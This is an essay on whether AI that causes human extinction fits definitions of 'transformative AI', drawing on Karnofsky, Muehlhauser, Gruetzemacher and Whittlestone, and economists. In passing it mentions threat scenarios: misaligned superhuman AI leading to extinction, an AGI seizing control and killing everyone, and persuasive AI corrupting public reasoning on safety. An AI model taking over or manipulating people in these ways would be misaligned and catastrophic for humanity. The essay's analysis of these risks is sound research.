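# Should AI that causes human extinction count as transformative AI?

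## What the term means and what is in dispute

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) set out the idea for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Forecasters, economists and AI governance researchers have since adopted the term, often with their own wording. The term is unrelated to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

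Many of the same people think that advanced AI could kill everyone. Whether such AI would count as transformative is a question of definition, but it matters in practice because the term appears in forecasts, funding decisions and economic models. For example, a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of transformative AI by some date may or may not be including outcomes in which AI has caused human extinction by then.

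### A word for effects

Older terms for advanced AI describe what a system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, is an intellect far better than human minds in virtually every field. Karnofsky wanted a term for what a system does to the world. A funder comparing causes asks how many people a development would affect and how deeply, and arguing over whether a machine is conscious does not help much in answering those questions.

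He also thought that AI could change the world without being general. A system might read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology on the scale of the industrial revolution, yet still be poor at most other things people do. He also gave the example of a leap in surveillance, though he thought that whether it counted would depend on the details. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, an introductory article from 2022, says that AI that could do most people's work would certainly transform society, but that AI could also transform society without reaching human-level ability. The article adds that a drawback of the term is that people find such a system harder to picture than one they can compare with themselves.

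Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar case. They argued that terms such as AGI imply that concern should focus on human-like or very general systems, when a much wider range of systems deserves attention. They also saw the breadth of "transformative AI" as a weakness. They compared four earlier definitions and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without defining "radical". Another placed transformative AI somewhere between narrow systems and superintelligence, which describes its abilities rather than its effects.

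Economists still mix definitions by ability with definitions by effect. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the term for AI that eventually outperforms people at every economically valuable task. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, explain it with the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center", from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Extinction poses a difficulty only for definitions by effect. Under a definition by ability, a system with the required abilities qualifies whatever it goes on to do, and a less able system does not qualify even if it kills everyone.

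Such definitions have another drawback, which AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas points out in LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms. People may be able to tell that a system was transformative only after it has spread through the economy. This is an inconvenience for most effects, but after human extinction nobody would be left to make the assessment, so anyone who wants extinction to count has to settle that beforehand.

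### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Human extinction means the death of all human beings. Existential catastrophe is broader and includes both extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. It is what happens when an existential risk comes true. Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) gave the definition that most later writers quote, in which an existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways.

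Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, defined by technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches it. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity in a way that permanently forfeits most of the achievable value. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments permanently ruin them. A stable world regime that permanently blocked technological change would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. People might live under it for millions of years, some contentedly, but humanity would never become most of what it could have been.

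Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whether or not it is human. If AI killed every human being and then built a lasting civilization, the case would fall outside his extinction class, because intelligent life from Earth would continue. Whether it was a catastrophe would depend on what the successors were like. Bostrom considers a future in which machines without consciousness replace biological minds. Such a future might be very wealthy yet "in a relevant sense uninhabited", and he counts it as a flawed realization. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also weighs whether to focus on the human species or on intelligent, sentient life more generally. She adds that location should not matter in itself. If people had moved to equally good settlements on other planets, the loss of life on Earth would not be an existential catastrophe.

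On some views of how valuable humanity's successors would be, AI could therefore cause human extinction without causing an existential catastrophe. It could also cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. A definition of transformative AI that mentions one of these outcomes does not necessarily cover the other.

Public discussion blurs extinction with other catastrophes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, and notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization. A 2015 technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former institute at Oxford, recommended using the term "extinction risk" in some contexts because everyone understands it.

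### Size, value and cause

Whether AI that causes human extinction counts as transformative involves three questions: how large the change is, whether it is good or bad, and whether AI caused it.

Size seems the easiest requirement for extinction to meet. EA Forum's *Transformative development*, a wiki entry that extends Karnofsky's idea beyond AI, requires only significance, and human extinction would be more significant than the industrial revolution. A reader might still doubt that extinction is a *transition*, because the agricultural and industrial revolutions moved people from one way of living to another and people survived them. Karnofsky later described transformative AI as "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". The word "us" could suggest survivors, though that probably reads too much into one pronoun. The article from Our World in Data quotes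 the phrase as the standard for transformative AI, then describes possible outcomes that range from a flourishing future to the destruction of one.

The evidence suggests fairly clearly that the term "transformative AI" does not imply a good outcome. In a short note on what it meant by the term, Open Philanthropy described its aim as helping to ensure "broadly beneficial outcomes" from transformative AI, which would be unnecessary if transformative AI were beneficial by definition. LawAI's review lists six definitions of transformative AI, none of which requires a good outcome. Maas mostly sets aside terms for desirable systems, such as "friendly AI" and "aligned AI", as a separate subject.

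Some wording leans towards excluding extinction. The wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, describes transformative AI by its effects on "humanity's well-being", which AI would influence through the economy, state power and international security. The edit history in Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* shows that well-being was previously one item in a list with those others, until an editor made it the overall category. Even the later version could still include extinction, because an effect on well-being can be terrible.

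Causation is harder to settle, partly because Karnofsky's definitions set different standards for it. His short definition has AI that "precipitates" a transition, while parts of his longer one require a technology to be the "most significant driver". A minor factor could meet the first standard but not the second. An AI system that took over the world and killed everyone would meet both. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* describes less direct routes. A company or government that dismisses the risks might use fairly weak AI to win the argument over safety, or persuasive AI might damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer solve the problem. Either would be a point of no return, after which people could not prevent the bad outcome, even if the deaths came years later and from a different system. It is not obvious which system would then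 count as transformative, or how much of the cause would lie with the people using it.

An extinction is evidence about AI only if AI helped to cause it. A nuclear war could kill everyone in a decade of advanced AI without AI having played any part. A forecasting question that treated every extinction as an AI extinction would wrongly count that war.

### Three possible definitions

Few people have written about this question explicitly. One exception is a forecasting prize from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, which counted extinction automatically. Otherwise, readers mostly have to infer positions from the wording of definitions, which were usually written with other problems in mind. Karnofsky stated that his 2016 post did not discuss the risks of AI, so the absence of extinction from his definition is weak evidence about how he would have classified it. Sorting these writers into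 camps would be misleading, but their wording suggests two possible answers, and a third is possible in principle.

Under an *inclusive* definition, AI that causes human extinction is transformative. The appeal is that a term for AI's largest effects should cover extinction, the largest of all. Maas gives the clearest wording in *Components of strategic clarity*, a forum post on AI governance. He defines transformative AI by extreme and practically irreversible effects on society's long-term path, "including disruption comparable to the industrial revolution, and/or potential existential risks". Read literally, this is very broad, because a system can pose a risk of catastrophe without ever causing one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, introduces the term "prepotent AI" for AI that would transform the Earth at least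 as much as humanity has and that humanity could not stop. Critch and Krueger treat it as a subset of transformative AI. Their definition does not specify whether people survive.

Many writers accept that transformative AI might *go on* to kill everyone. Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, calls it a filter, beyond which civilization will either greatly speed up its growth or vanish. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, list safety risks next to economic growth among nine "Grand Challenges". An inclusive definition goes further by counting any AI that kills everyone as transformative, even if it had changed nothing else beforehand.

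A *growth-based* definition counts AI as transformative only if it greatly speeds up economic growth, or could do so. It appeals to people because economists already measure and model growth. The usual measure for this purpose is gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. The researcher Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Kokotajlo, who objects to the approach, thought this had become the standard definition. An AI that could multiply growth but killed everyone in its first week would count as transformative only if the definition includes potential growth. By contrast, in Bostrom's uninhabited future, the economy could boom with no people in it if the output of machines counts towards GWP.

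A *beneficial-only* definition would count only transformations that leave humanity alive and better off. It would match the everyday use of "transformative" as praise, and forecasts of transformative AI would not rise merely because forecasters became more afraid of extinction. None of the definitions above is beneficial-only, so it is safer to treat this as an assumption that some readers bring to the term. The comparison with past revolutions may encourage that assumption, since many people associate the industrial revolution with rising living standards. But the comparison can also be used as a warning. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* reports a joint statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers warned of a change "larger than the Industrial Revolution" and called for guardrails.

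Applied to the same events, the definitions give different verdicts:

| What happens | Inclusive | Growth-based | Beneficial-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI multiplies growth and people prosper | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| AI multiplies growth, then kills everyone | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| AI kills everyone before growth changes | Counts | Counts only if the AI could have multiplied growth | Does not count |
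| AI helps a regime to halt technological change for good, and people survive | Depends on how large the change is | Counts only if the AI could have multiplied growth | Does not count |

Inclusive and growth-based definitions differ on AI that causes human extinction before any change in economic growth. Kokotajlo gives a reason to take this case seriously. He writes that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, but none can speed up the growth of the whole world economy. If the same holds for AI systems, they could become able to cause such a catastrophe before they can speed up growth.

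## Open Philanthropy's comparison with past revolutions

Karnofsky gave two definitions of transformative AI in 2016. The rough one, which later writers usually quote, asks only that AI set off a change on at least the scale of those two revolutions, in farming and in industry. Because this left a lot to the reader's judgment, he added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

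- **Research:** AI that could do everything human scientists need to do to develop some other technology, without human help, if that technology "ultimately becomes widely credited" with being the main driver of a transition on the same scale.
- **Jobs:** AI that could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without human help and for about what human workers cost.
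- **AI-centered technology:** surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its center, if it becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

The jobs description covers only what AI can do, so a system could fit it before anyone used it. The descriptions of research and of AI-centered technology also depend on what happens in the world. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought AI meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. He called the detailed definition "far from precise", and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone later included his wording among the definitions they found ambiguous.

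The comparison with past revolutions came from how Open Philanthropy chose causes. It practiced what it called hits-based giving, in which a rare and very large success makes up for many grants that achieve little. A funder working this way wants to know the largest effect a cause could have, even if that effect is unlikely. In US policy, Open Philanthropy had considered reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought some causes needed a larger scale of comparison, so he asked which developments in history had mattered most and whether anything in a given cause could match them. He thought of the agricultural and industrial revolutions because he believed both had permanently changed the nature of civilization.

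He was using the revolutions to measure size. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he also wrote that economic and technological development had historically been highly beneficial, and he expected the effects of AI to be mostly positive. But he wanted to fund work on AI partly because the "difference between best- and worst-case imaginable outcomes" was so large. The funder is now called Coefficient Giving and still has a fund for "Navigating Transformative AI", according to the introduction to *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026).

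### How extinction fits the wording

Human extinction would affect everyone alive about as deeply as anything could, so it would score very highly on the funder's own test of importance. Neither definition requires a good outcome, and the mention of autonomous weapons makes it hard to believe that Karnofsky had only good outcomes in mind. Later in the same post, he listed developments other than AI that he thought could be transformative in principle. These included hopeful ones, such as very cheap and clean energy, but also global catastrophic risks, "particularly pandemics and worst-case climate change", which would be transformative through the harm they did. Some people could survive either of these, so the list is good evidence that a transformative change can be terrible, but weaker evidence that it can kill everyone.

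The main obstacle to counting extinction as transformative is the phrase "widely credited", because nobody would be left to give the credit. Suppose an AI system with great ability in one branch of science, and little ability elsewhere, develops a technology that kills everyone within weeks. The system does not fit the research description, which requires that credit, or the jobs description, because it cannot do most jobs. It might fit the description of AI-centered technology, but a technology that merely came out of an AI system's research may not have AI at its center. The rough definition would still cover the system if extinction counts as a transition.

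The phrase probably deserves little weight, since it appears only in the research description. Karnofsky also wanted the detailed definition to help someone judge, at some future date, whether transformative AI had arrived. Anyone making that judgment would be alive and would naturally look at what other people thought had caused the change. He may not have considered human extinction, which would leave no one to make the judgment.

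In many extinction scenarios the phrase would make no difference, because AI that could overpower humanity could probably also do most paid work. It would then be transformative under the jobs description before it harmed anyone. Karnofsky usually described the danger in that order. In his companion post, a global catastrophe might result from misuse of transformative AI or from an accident with it, though he thought the idea of such an accident made sense only for certain kinds of transformative AI. His later blog post *Forecasting Transformative AI* put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50%. If it did arrive, he saw at least a 50% chance that digital people, misaligned AI or something else would soon replace humans as the main force in world events.

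This order affects how to read the funder's forecasts. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He drew on surveys about when AI would match people in most professions, recent progress in deep learning, and conversations with technical advisers about which problems remained unsolved. This evidence was about what AI would be able to do, and he did not estimate how likely a less able system was to kill everyone first. A reader whose definition includes any AI that causes extinction would have to raise his figure to account for that possibility.

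### What the six measures would show

In 2019 Open Philanthropy published a note by Luke Muehlhauser, then on its staff, because most people misunderstood the definition when they first came across it. They tended to think of the "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the size of change he meant, Muehlhauser charted six measures of "human empowerment and well-being" across recorded history. The chart came from his longer 2017 study, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, which he presented as a personal project and not as the funder's position.

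Muehlhauser looked for measures with usable estimates going back to about 1000 BCE. He wanted to include happiness and the quality of people's social lives, but found no long-run data on them. The historian Ian Morris supplied the estimates of energy use and war-making capacity, which cover only the leading societies of East and West. War-making capacity may seem an odd measure of well-being, but Muehlhauser used it to represent technological power in general, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can move people and goods just as fast. An arms race driven by AI would therefore appear on his chart as a gain, at least until someone used the weapons.

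The table gives the changes he found, followed by what would become of each measure if everyone died:

| Measure | Change with industrialization | With no people left |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Rose by about 36 years | Undefined |
| GDP per person, in 1990 international dollars | Rose from 200 or less to 6,539 in 2000 | Undefined |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Fell from nearly everyone | Undefined |
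| Energy captured per person per day | Rose steeply after 1800 | Undefined |
| War-making capacity, on Morris's scale | Rose from under 0.2 points before 1600 to 250 in 2000 | Zero, unless the capacity of machines counts |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Rose from almost no one | Undefined |

Muehlhauser wrote that if a nearby supernova destroyed all life on Earth, it would set every measure to zero and "would clearly qualify as an event of transformative negative impact". This is much more explicit about extinction than anything in Karnofsky's definitions, and Muehlhauser later explained the term on Open Philanthropy's behalf. Although his example was a supernova, he was discussing how large a change has to be to count as transformative, and the size of an extinction does not depend on its cause.

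His arithmetic is less secure than his verdict, because five of the six measures are averages or shares, which are undefined, not zero, when there are no people. Life expectancy would fall below one year in the year that everyone died and would have no value after that. For extreme poverty, zero would be the best possible score, since it would normally mean that nobody was poor. The lines on the chart would therefore stop, and the data alone could not show whether stopping is a larger change than falling a long way. Most people would readily judge that it is, but they would be relying on their own view of extinction.

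The measures work better for catastrophes with survivors. Muehlhauser estimated that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, and that the First World War and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed about 4.1%. As far as he could tell, none of these events had a lasting effect on the long-run trends. He guessed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that he would begin to worry seriously about a transformative negative change if a catastrophe killed 15% of humanity, or about 1.1 billion people at the time. He meant something like an industrial revolution in reverse that returned well-being to its earlier level or lower within a century or two. He added that a global authoritarian regime might cause such a change while killing far fewer people.

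The funder's note also bears on when AI would become transformative. In a footnote, Muehlhauser explained that the full effects of AI need not appear within the next few decades, as long as developments in AI have more or less "locked in" those effects by then. He compared this to the industrial revolution, whose eventual impact may have been all but certain by 1810, when little of it had happened. If the same reasoning applies to extinction, AI could become transformative once extinction became unavoidable, perhaps years before anyone died. People would then be alive to notice, although they might not realize what had happened.

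### How people fared in earlier revolutions

Only evidence can show whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions improved life for the people who lived through them, and for farming the evidence is fairly discouraging. This matters for readers who may accept the argument so far but still feel that a comparable change ought to be an improvement.

Karnofsky came to think that farming had made life worse for the average person. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, he argued that it moved many people from small mobile groups with little formal hierarchy into settled societies with powerful leaders and often slavery. He thought rates of violent death had roughly doubled. He found no clear gain in height or child survival to offset this, although the population grew a great deal. His sources included studies of recent hunter-gatherers, who may not resemble prehistoric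 ones, and he wrote that he could easily imagine changing his mind.

Skeletons offer more direct evidence, because poor nutrition and disease in childhood leave adults shorter. In parts of Europe, early farmers were about 1.5 inches (4 cm) shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, according to Archaeology's *Europe's First Farmers May Have Been Shorter Than Expected* (2022). People recovered most of that height by the Iron Age, thousands of years later. The fall seems to have been larger in South Asia, where *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* estimates it at about 9 cm for men. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* describes a review that found declining height in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. Height stayed the same or rose in some places, including some where people had moved to growing rice in flooded fields.

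It is harder to show that farming caused the decline. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) estimates the heights of 361 people who lived in and around Italy over the past 30,000 years, and uses more than 5,000 radiocarbon dates to trace population size. Farming arrived about 8,100 years ago and the population grew quickly, peaking about 600 years later. Average height was lowest about 6,500 years ago. But people had been getting shorter for thousands of years before the first farms, and the decline steepened about 9,000 years ago, also before farming. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* reports that body size was falling before farming in many other regions too. The safest conclusion is that early farmers were often in poor health, and that farming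 did not quickly make them healthier.

The record for early industrial Britain is better, though for decades workers' pay lagged behind output. On widely used estimates, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) rose by only 12%. Economic historians call this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the English working class at the time. The gap is much smaller in more recent estimates, but wages still grew more slowly than output. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123%, faster than output per worker.

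Rising material living standards also did not always bring better health or shorter working hours. An LSE article (2022) describes a composite measure of welfare for England in this period, which its author and Herman de Jong developed for this reason. Muehlhauser likewise thought that industrialization usually took several decades to raise the well-being of a country's population as a whole.

Some economic historians view industrialization more favorably. *When Did Growth Begin?*, a study of English productivity from 1250 to 1870, attributes the stagnant wages to rapid population growth, which pushed pay down. If so, slower industrialization might have left workers even poorer. The University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* describes a similar view, that people were poor in the early nineteenth century because there had been no industry for thousands of years before.

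A definition that counted only changes that left people better off might exclude the agricultural revolution, one of the two examples in Karnofsky's definition, unless it also counted benefits that arrived thousands of years later. The history therefore shows that a transformative change can be harmful, but it offers less support for including extinction. Both revolutions increased the number of people, and later generations lived to enjoy whatever gains eventually came, whereas extinction would leave no later generations.

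### Whether a transformation needs survivors

A more serious argument for exclusion is that transforming something means turning it into something else. A caterpillar is transformed when it becomes a butterfly, but not when a bird eats it, even though being eaten makes a very large difference to it. By the same reasoning, farming and industry transformed humanity, whereas extinction would only end it. This argument does not depend on extinction being bad, so evidence that past revolutions did harm does not answer it.

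Neither Karnofsky nor Muehlhauser discussed the argument, but some of the language used about the term fits it. Karnofsky described the two revolutions as changes "in the nature of civilization", and a civilization must exist to have a nature. The wiki entry shared by Alignment Forum and LessWrong refers to "humanity's well-being", which raises the same difficulty because an extinct humanity has no level of well-being.

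The natural reply is that the thing transformed could be the world, or the course of its history. Karnofsky's language suits this reading. He wrote that transformative AI needs only enough ability "to bring about major changes in the world", and he chose the two revolutions by looking for the most significant developments in history. The Earth would still exist after human extinction, and its history would take a very different course. Similarly, it is normal to say that an asteroid transformed life on Earth 66 million years ago, although most of the dinosaurs died out without turning into anything else.

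This reply makes the comparison with past revolutions less exact. Muehlhauser's measures all concern people and their societies, so if the subject is the world as a whole, someone has to explain what makes a change to it as large as the industrial revolution. This matters little for extinction, which would end farming, industry and everything else people do. It would matter more for smaller changes, where the answer could depend on the choice of measure.

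The argument for exclusion also depends on what has to survive. Suppose that AI kills everyone and then goes on building cities, doing research and trading with other AI systems. Civilization may have survived, in which case a definition that requires only its survival would count this extinction as a transformation. The same definition would exclude an extinction after which the machines soon broke down, because civilization would have ended too. To exclude both cases, a definition has to require that humanity survive.

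Requiring humanity to survive leads to an odd result. Suppose that AI killed 99% of humanity and left the rest living as people did before the industrial revolution. This would clearly be a transformative negative change by Muehlhauser's standard, but it would no longer count as transformative if the AI then killed the survivors. A defender of the requirement could accept this, since ordinary language also distinguishes an illness that changes someone's life from one that ends it. That seems reasonable as a point about the English word, but Karnofsky introduced the term to help a funder find the developments that would affect the most people most deeply. For that purpose, it would make little sense to stop counting a catastrophe when it killed the last survivors.

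## Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels of transformation

Karnofsky's comparison with past revolutions sets a single, very high bar. By 2019 other writers were also using "transformative AI" for smaller changes, including some that AI was already bringing about. In response, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) separated changes on the scale of electricity from changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. The final version of the paper, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (*Futures*, 2022), has three levels of transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone did not assign human extinction to any level, but their criteria are detailed enough to place it in most cases.

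### The definitions they compared

The final version compares Karnofsky's definition with three others. The broadest is from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. His *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda written at the Future of Humanity Institute, defined transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone criticized this wording for leaving "radical" undefined.

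Dafoe had deliberately kept the definition broad. He noted in a footnote that people used the word for anything from the reorganization of an industry to a new agricultural revolution, and he chose a meaning in between. He called the largest changes "revolutionary impacts". Limiting the definition to those would have kept attention on what mattered most, but he worried that researchers would then overlook developments that seemed small at first. Most people who saw the first domesticated plants or steam engines would not have thought them revolutionary.

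His agenda also lists four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. One is that people build broadly superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values, "leading to human extinction or other permanent loss in value". Dafoe did not discuss whether extinction would itself be the transformation, but a definition based on radical changes in welfare would almost certainly include it.

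In a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, Baobao Zhang and Dafoe referred to advanced systems "whose long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found comparisons of this kind more specific than Dafoe's earlier definition, but thought it was still far from obvious what a comparable change would look like or how AI would bring it about. Extinction fits Zhang and Dafoe's wording fairly easily, since its impact would be permanent and the impact need not be good to meet the definition.

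The remaining definition is based on ability. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, placed AI systems on a spectrum from those built for a single task, such as the Go-playing system AlphaGo, to superintelligence, with transformative AI somewhere in the middle. His extreme example of superintelligence was Bostrom's warning about a system that might take over the world and eliminate humans as an unintended result of its programming. Read literally, this definition excludes both a superintelligence that killed everyone, because it would be too capable, and a narrow tool that did so, because it would not be capable enough. Horowitz probably did not intend either result, since his article was about the military effects of narrow AI and he mentioned the other categories mainly to set them aside.

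The confusion Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted to clear up has continued, sometimes in citations of their own work. In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, cited the first version of their paper for the idea that transformative AI means change comparable to the industrial revolution. In that version, change on that scale is *radically* transformative, and plain "transformative AI" requires much less.

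### Irreversibility, breadth and extremity

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge a change by whether it is practically irreversible, how broad it is and how extreme it is. They consider irreversibility the most important. A practically irreversible change may still be possible to undo in principle. One of their examples is the QWERTY keyboard, which has survived since the 1870s because so much else depends on it, even though many people think its layout is poor. Another is the invention of nuclear weapons, which permanently changed how great powers think about war. They wrote that they used the idea of being locked in to a path "without implications on the quality of the paths taken", so an irreversible change for the worse qualifies as readily as an improvement.

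Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone drew on work about environmental decisions to define irreversibility. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how long the effects last, how much it would cost to undo them, and whether what they affect could be replaced. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone summarize the last condition as a change that creates, destroys or impairs something irreplaceable, so their criterion explicitly covers destruction. Verbruggen's main example, climate change, is also harmful, and he thinks it could become absolutely irreversible.

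Human extinction would be permanent, and nobody would be left to undo it. It is less clear whether anything could substitute for humanity. Verbruggen notes that this depends on whether people value a thing for itself or for its function. Someone who cared only about civilization might accept machines that kept it going as a substitute.

In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 articles that made substantial use of these concepts and found that about three-quarters did not explicitly define them. They identified two senses of "irreversible". In the relative sense, a change cannot be undone within a period that matters to people, though it might be undone later. In the categorical sense, it can never be undone, and extinction is one of their examples. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone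 require only practical irreversibility, which is closer to the relative sense, so human extinction easily meets their standard.

Breadth is how much of life and society a change affects. The first version of the paper split this into generality (how many parts of life change) and fundamentality (how basic those parts are to the way people live, work and organize themselves). Electricity scores highly on generality, while nuclear weapons score much lower, though their effect on relations between great powers was fundamental. Extinction would end every human activity, so no change to human life could be broader.

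Extremity is harder to apply. In the first version, an extreme change is very large and happens over a short period. A slow extinction would be less extreme than a fast one, even though the result would be the same. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also look for unusual patterns in measures of human progress, citing Muehlhauser's work on the industrial revolution. Those measures are little help with extinction, because most are undefined once there are no people.

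### The levels and the word "potential"

The final version combines the criteria into three levels:

| Level | Change that the AI could lead to | Historical analogues |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one area of society, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
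| Radically transformative AI | Change that is also extreme enough to radically alter measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Economists call electricity and the internal combustion engine general purpose technologies because people use them throughout the economy, they lead to further inventions, and they raise productivity widely. In the first version of their paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggested that drone swarms might transform mainly one area, while the use of learning algorithms across many industries would have much broader effects. Their examples of radically transformative AI included machine intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most work. In the final version, they thought the middle level might arrive within a decade, possibly through larger language models.

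Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expected AI to have smaller transformative effects before radical ones, although the levels do not have to arrive in order. They expected this because, historically, the domestication of plants and the development of steam power came before the much larger changes they helped start. They also considered a "radical shift", in which a secret research program makes a breakthrough and changes the world without warning, but thought it very unlikely.

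The 2019 definitions cover AI that *leads to* a given amount of change, while the final version defines each level as AI *with the potential* to lead to it. The difference is important for extinction. Suppose an AI system could kill everyone, but its developers discover this and shut it down. The system would be transformative under the final wording because it could have caused extinction, but not under the 2019 wording unless it had already changed society in some other way.

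Defining the levels by potential also removes the problem that nobody would be left after an extinction to classify its cause, because people could classify the system beforehand from evidence about what it could do. But it is unclear how likely the change has to be. Nearly any powerful technology could contribute to a disaster through some unlikely series of events, and a definition that counted all of them would distinguish little. A forecaster would need to set a minimum probability or specify the conditions under which the system would have the effect.

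### Two ways that AI might kill everyone

An AGI that takes control of the world and kills everyone is radically transformative on any reasonable reading, because its effects are irreversible, extreme and as broad as possible. Even if it took over before affecting the economy, its potential would be enough for it to qualify.

An AI tool could help scientists with one kind of biological design and be of little use for anything else. If someone misused it to cause a pandemic that killed everyone, it would be unclear under the scheme whether to classify the tool by its narrow use or by its broad effect.

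The wording of the levels favors judging the tool by its effect. Each level describes the change that AI could lead to, and the change here is the same as in the first case. On that reading, the tool would be radically transformative even though it has none of the features of a general purpose technology: few people would use it, it might lead to no further inventions, and its contribution to productivity might be too small to notice.

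The historical analogues suggest the opposite answer. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use nuclear weapons as the analogue for narrowly transformative AI, the lowest level. Nuclear weapons are a specialized technology, but they could do enormous damage far outside warfare, and a large enough nuclear war could upend most aspects of life for the survivors. If the worst plausible outcome determined the level, nuclear weapons might belong well above the lowest one. By analogy, a biological tool would also be narrowly transformative, at least until someone used it to cause a catastrophe.

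The analogues and the definitions can be reconciled by treating the analogues as examples of change that has already happened and the definitions as descriptions of what AI could do. Nuclear weapons, for example, have so far mainly changed warfare and international politics, whatever they might do in the future. This reading seems better because it gives "potential" its ordinary meaning and does not make a technology's level depend on luck. However, it makes the analogues a poor guide to dangerous technologies that nobody has yet fully used.

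Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone came close to discussing the second case. In the first version, they warned that AI below the radical level might contribute to catastrophic or existential risks, for example by worsening the risks from biotechnology or nuclear weapons. They also suggested that AI that people would normally place on the middle level might play an important part in radical change by interacting with other risks. This supports classifying a tool by its eventual effect. But "an important part" doesn't specify how much the tool has to contribute. The person who misused it would be at least partly responsible, and might have succeeded with other methods. The organizers of the Future Fund's forecasting prize had to rule on a similar case, in which a human uses AI to cause extinction.

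The scheme more easily covers a regime that uses AI to stay in power forever. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone gave mass surveillance as an example of a technology that might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments, though they thought this would depend more on politics than on technology. Such a regime could qualify as a transformation even if economic growth stopped, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put more weight on permanence than on speed.

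### Later definitions and classifications

Convergence Analysis, a research organization that studies risks from AI, addresses narrow tools more directly. It defines transformative AI as AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". It based this wording on themes in Maas's review of definitions and used the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks. To show that AI could transform society without being generally intelligent or superintelligent, it includes an example in which a malicious actor uses advanced AI to develop and spread a virus that kills nearly all humans.

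A few people survive in that example, but if it counts as transformative, little in the definition suggests that a virus that killed everyone would not. The example also shows that AI can "cause" a change when a person deliberately uses it to do harm. Convergence Analysis chose "causes" over "has the potential to cause", which excludes a dangerous system that people shut down in time. The organization does not apply this requirement strictly, since it also distinguishes the date when someone develops transformative AI from the later date when that AI transforms society.

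Convergence Analysis proposes recognizing transformative AI by the share of people's current tasks that AI has automated, and suggests that AI could transform society once that share is large. But an AI-designed virus could kill almost everyone when AI had automated very little. A forecaster who used automation as the test would miss this event, even though Convergence Analysis's definition of transformative AI includes it.

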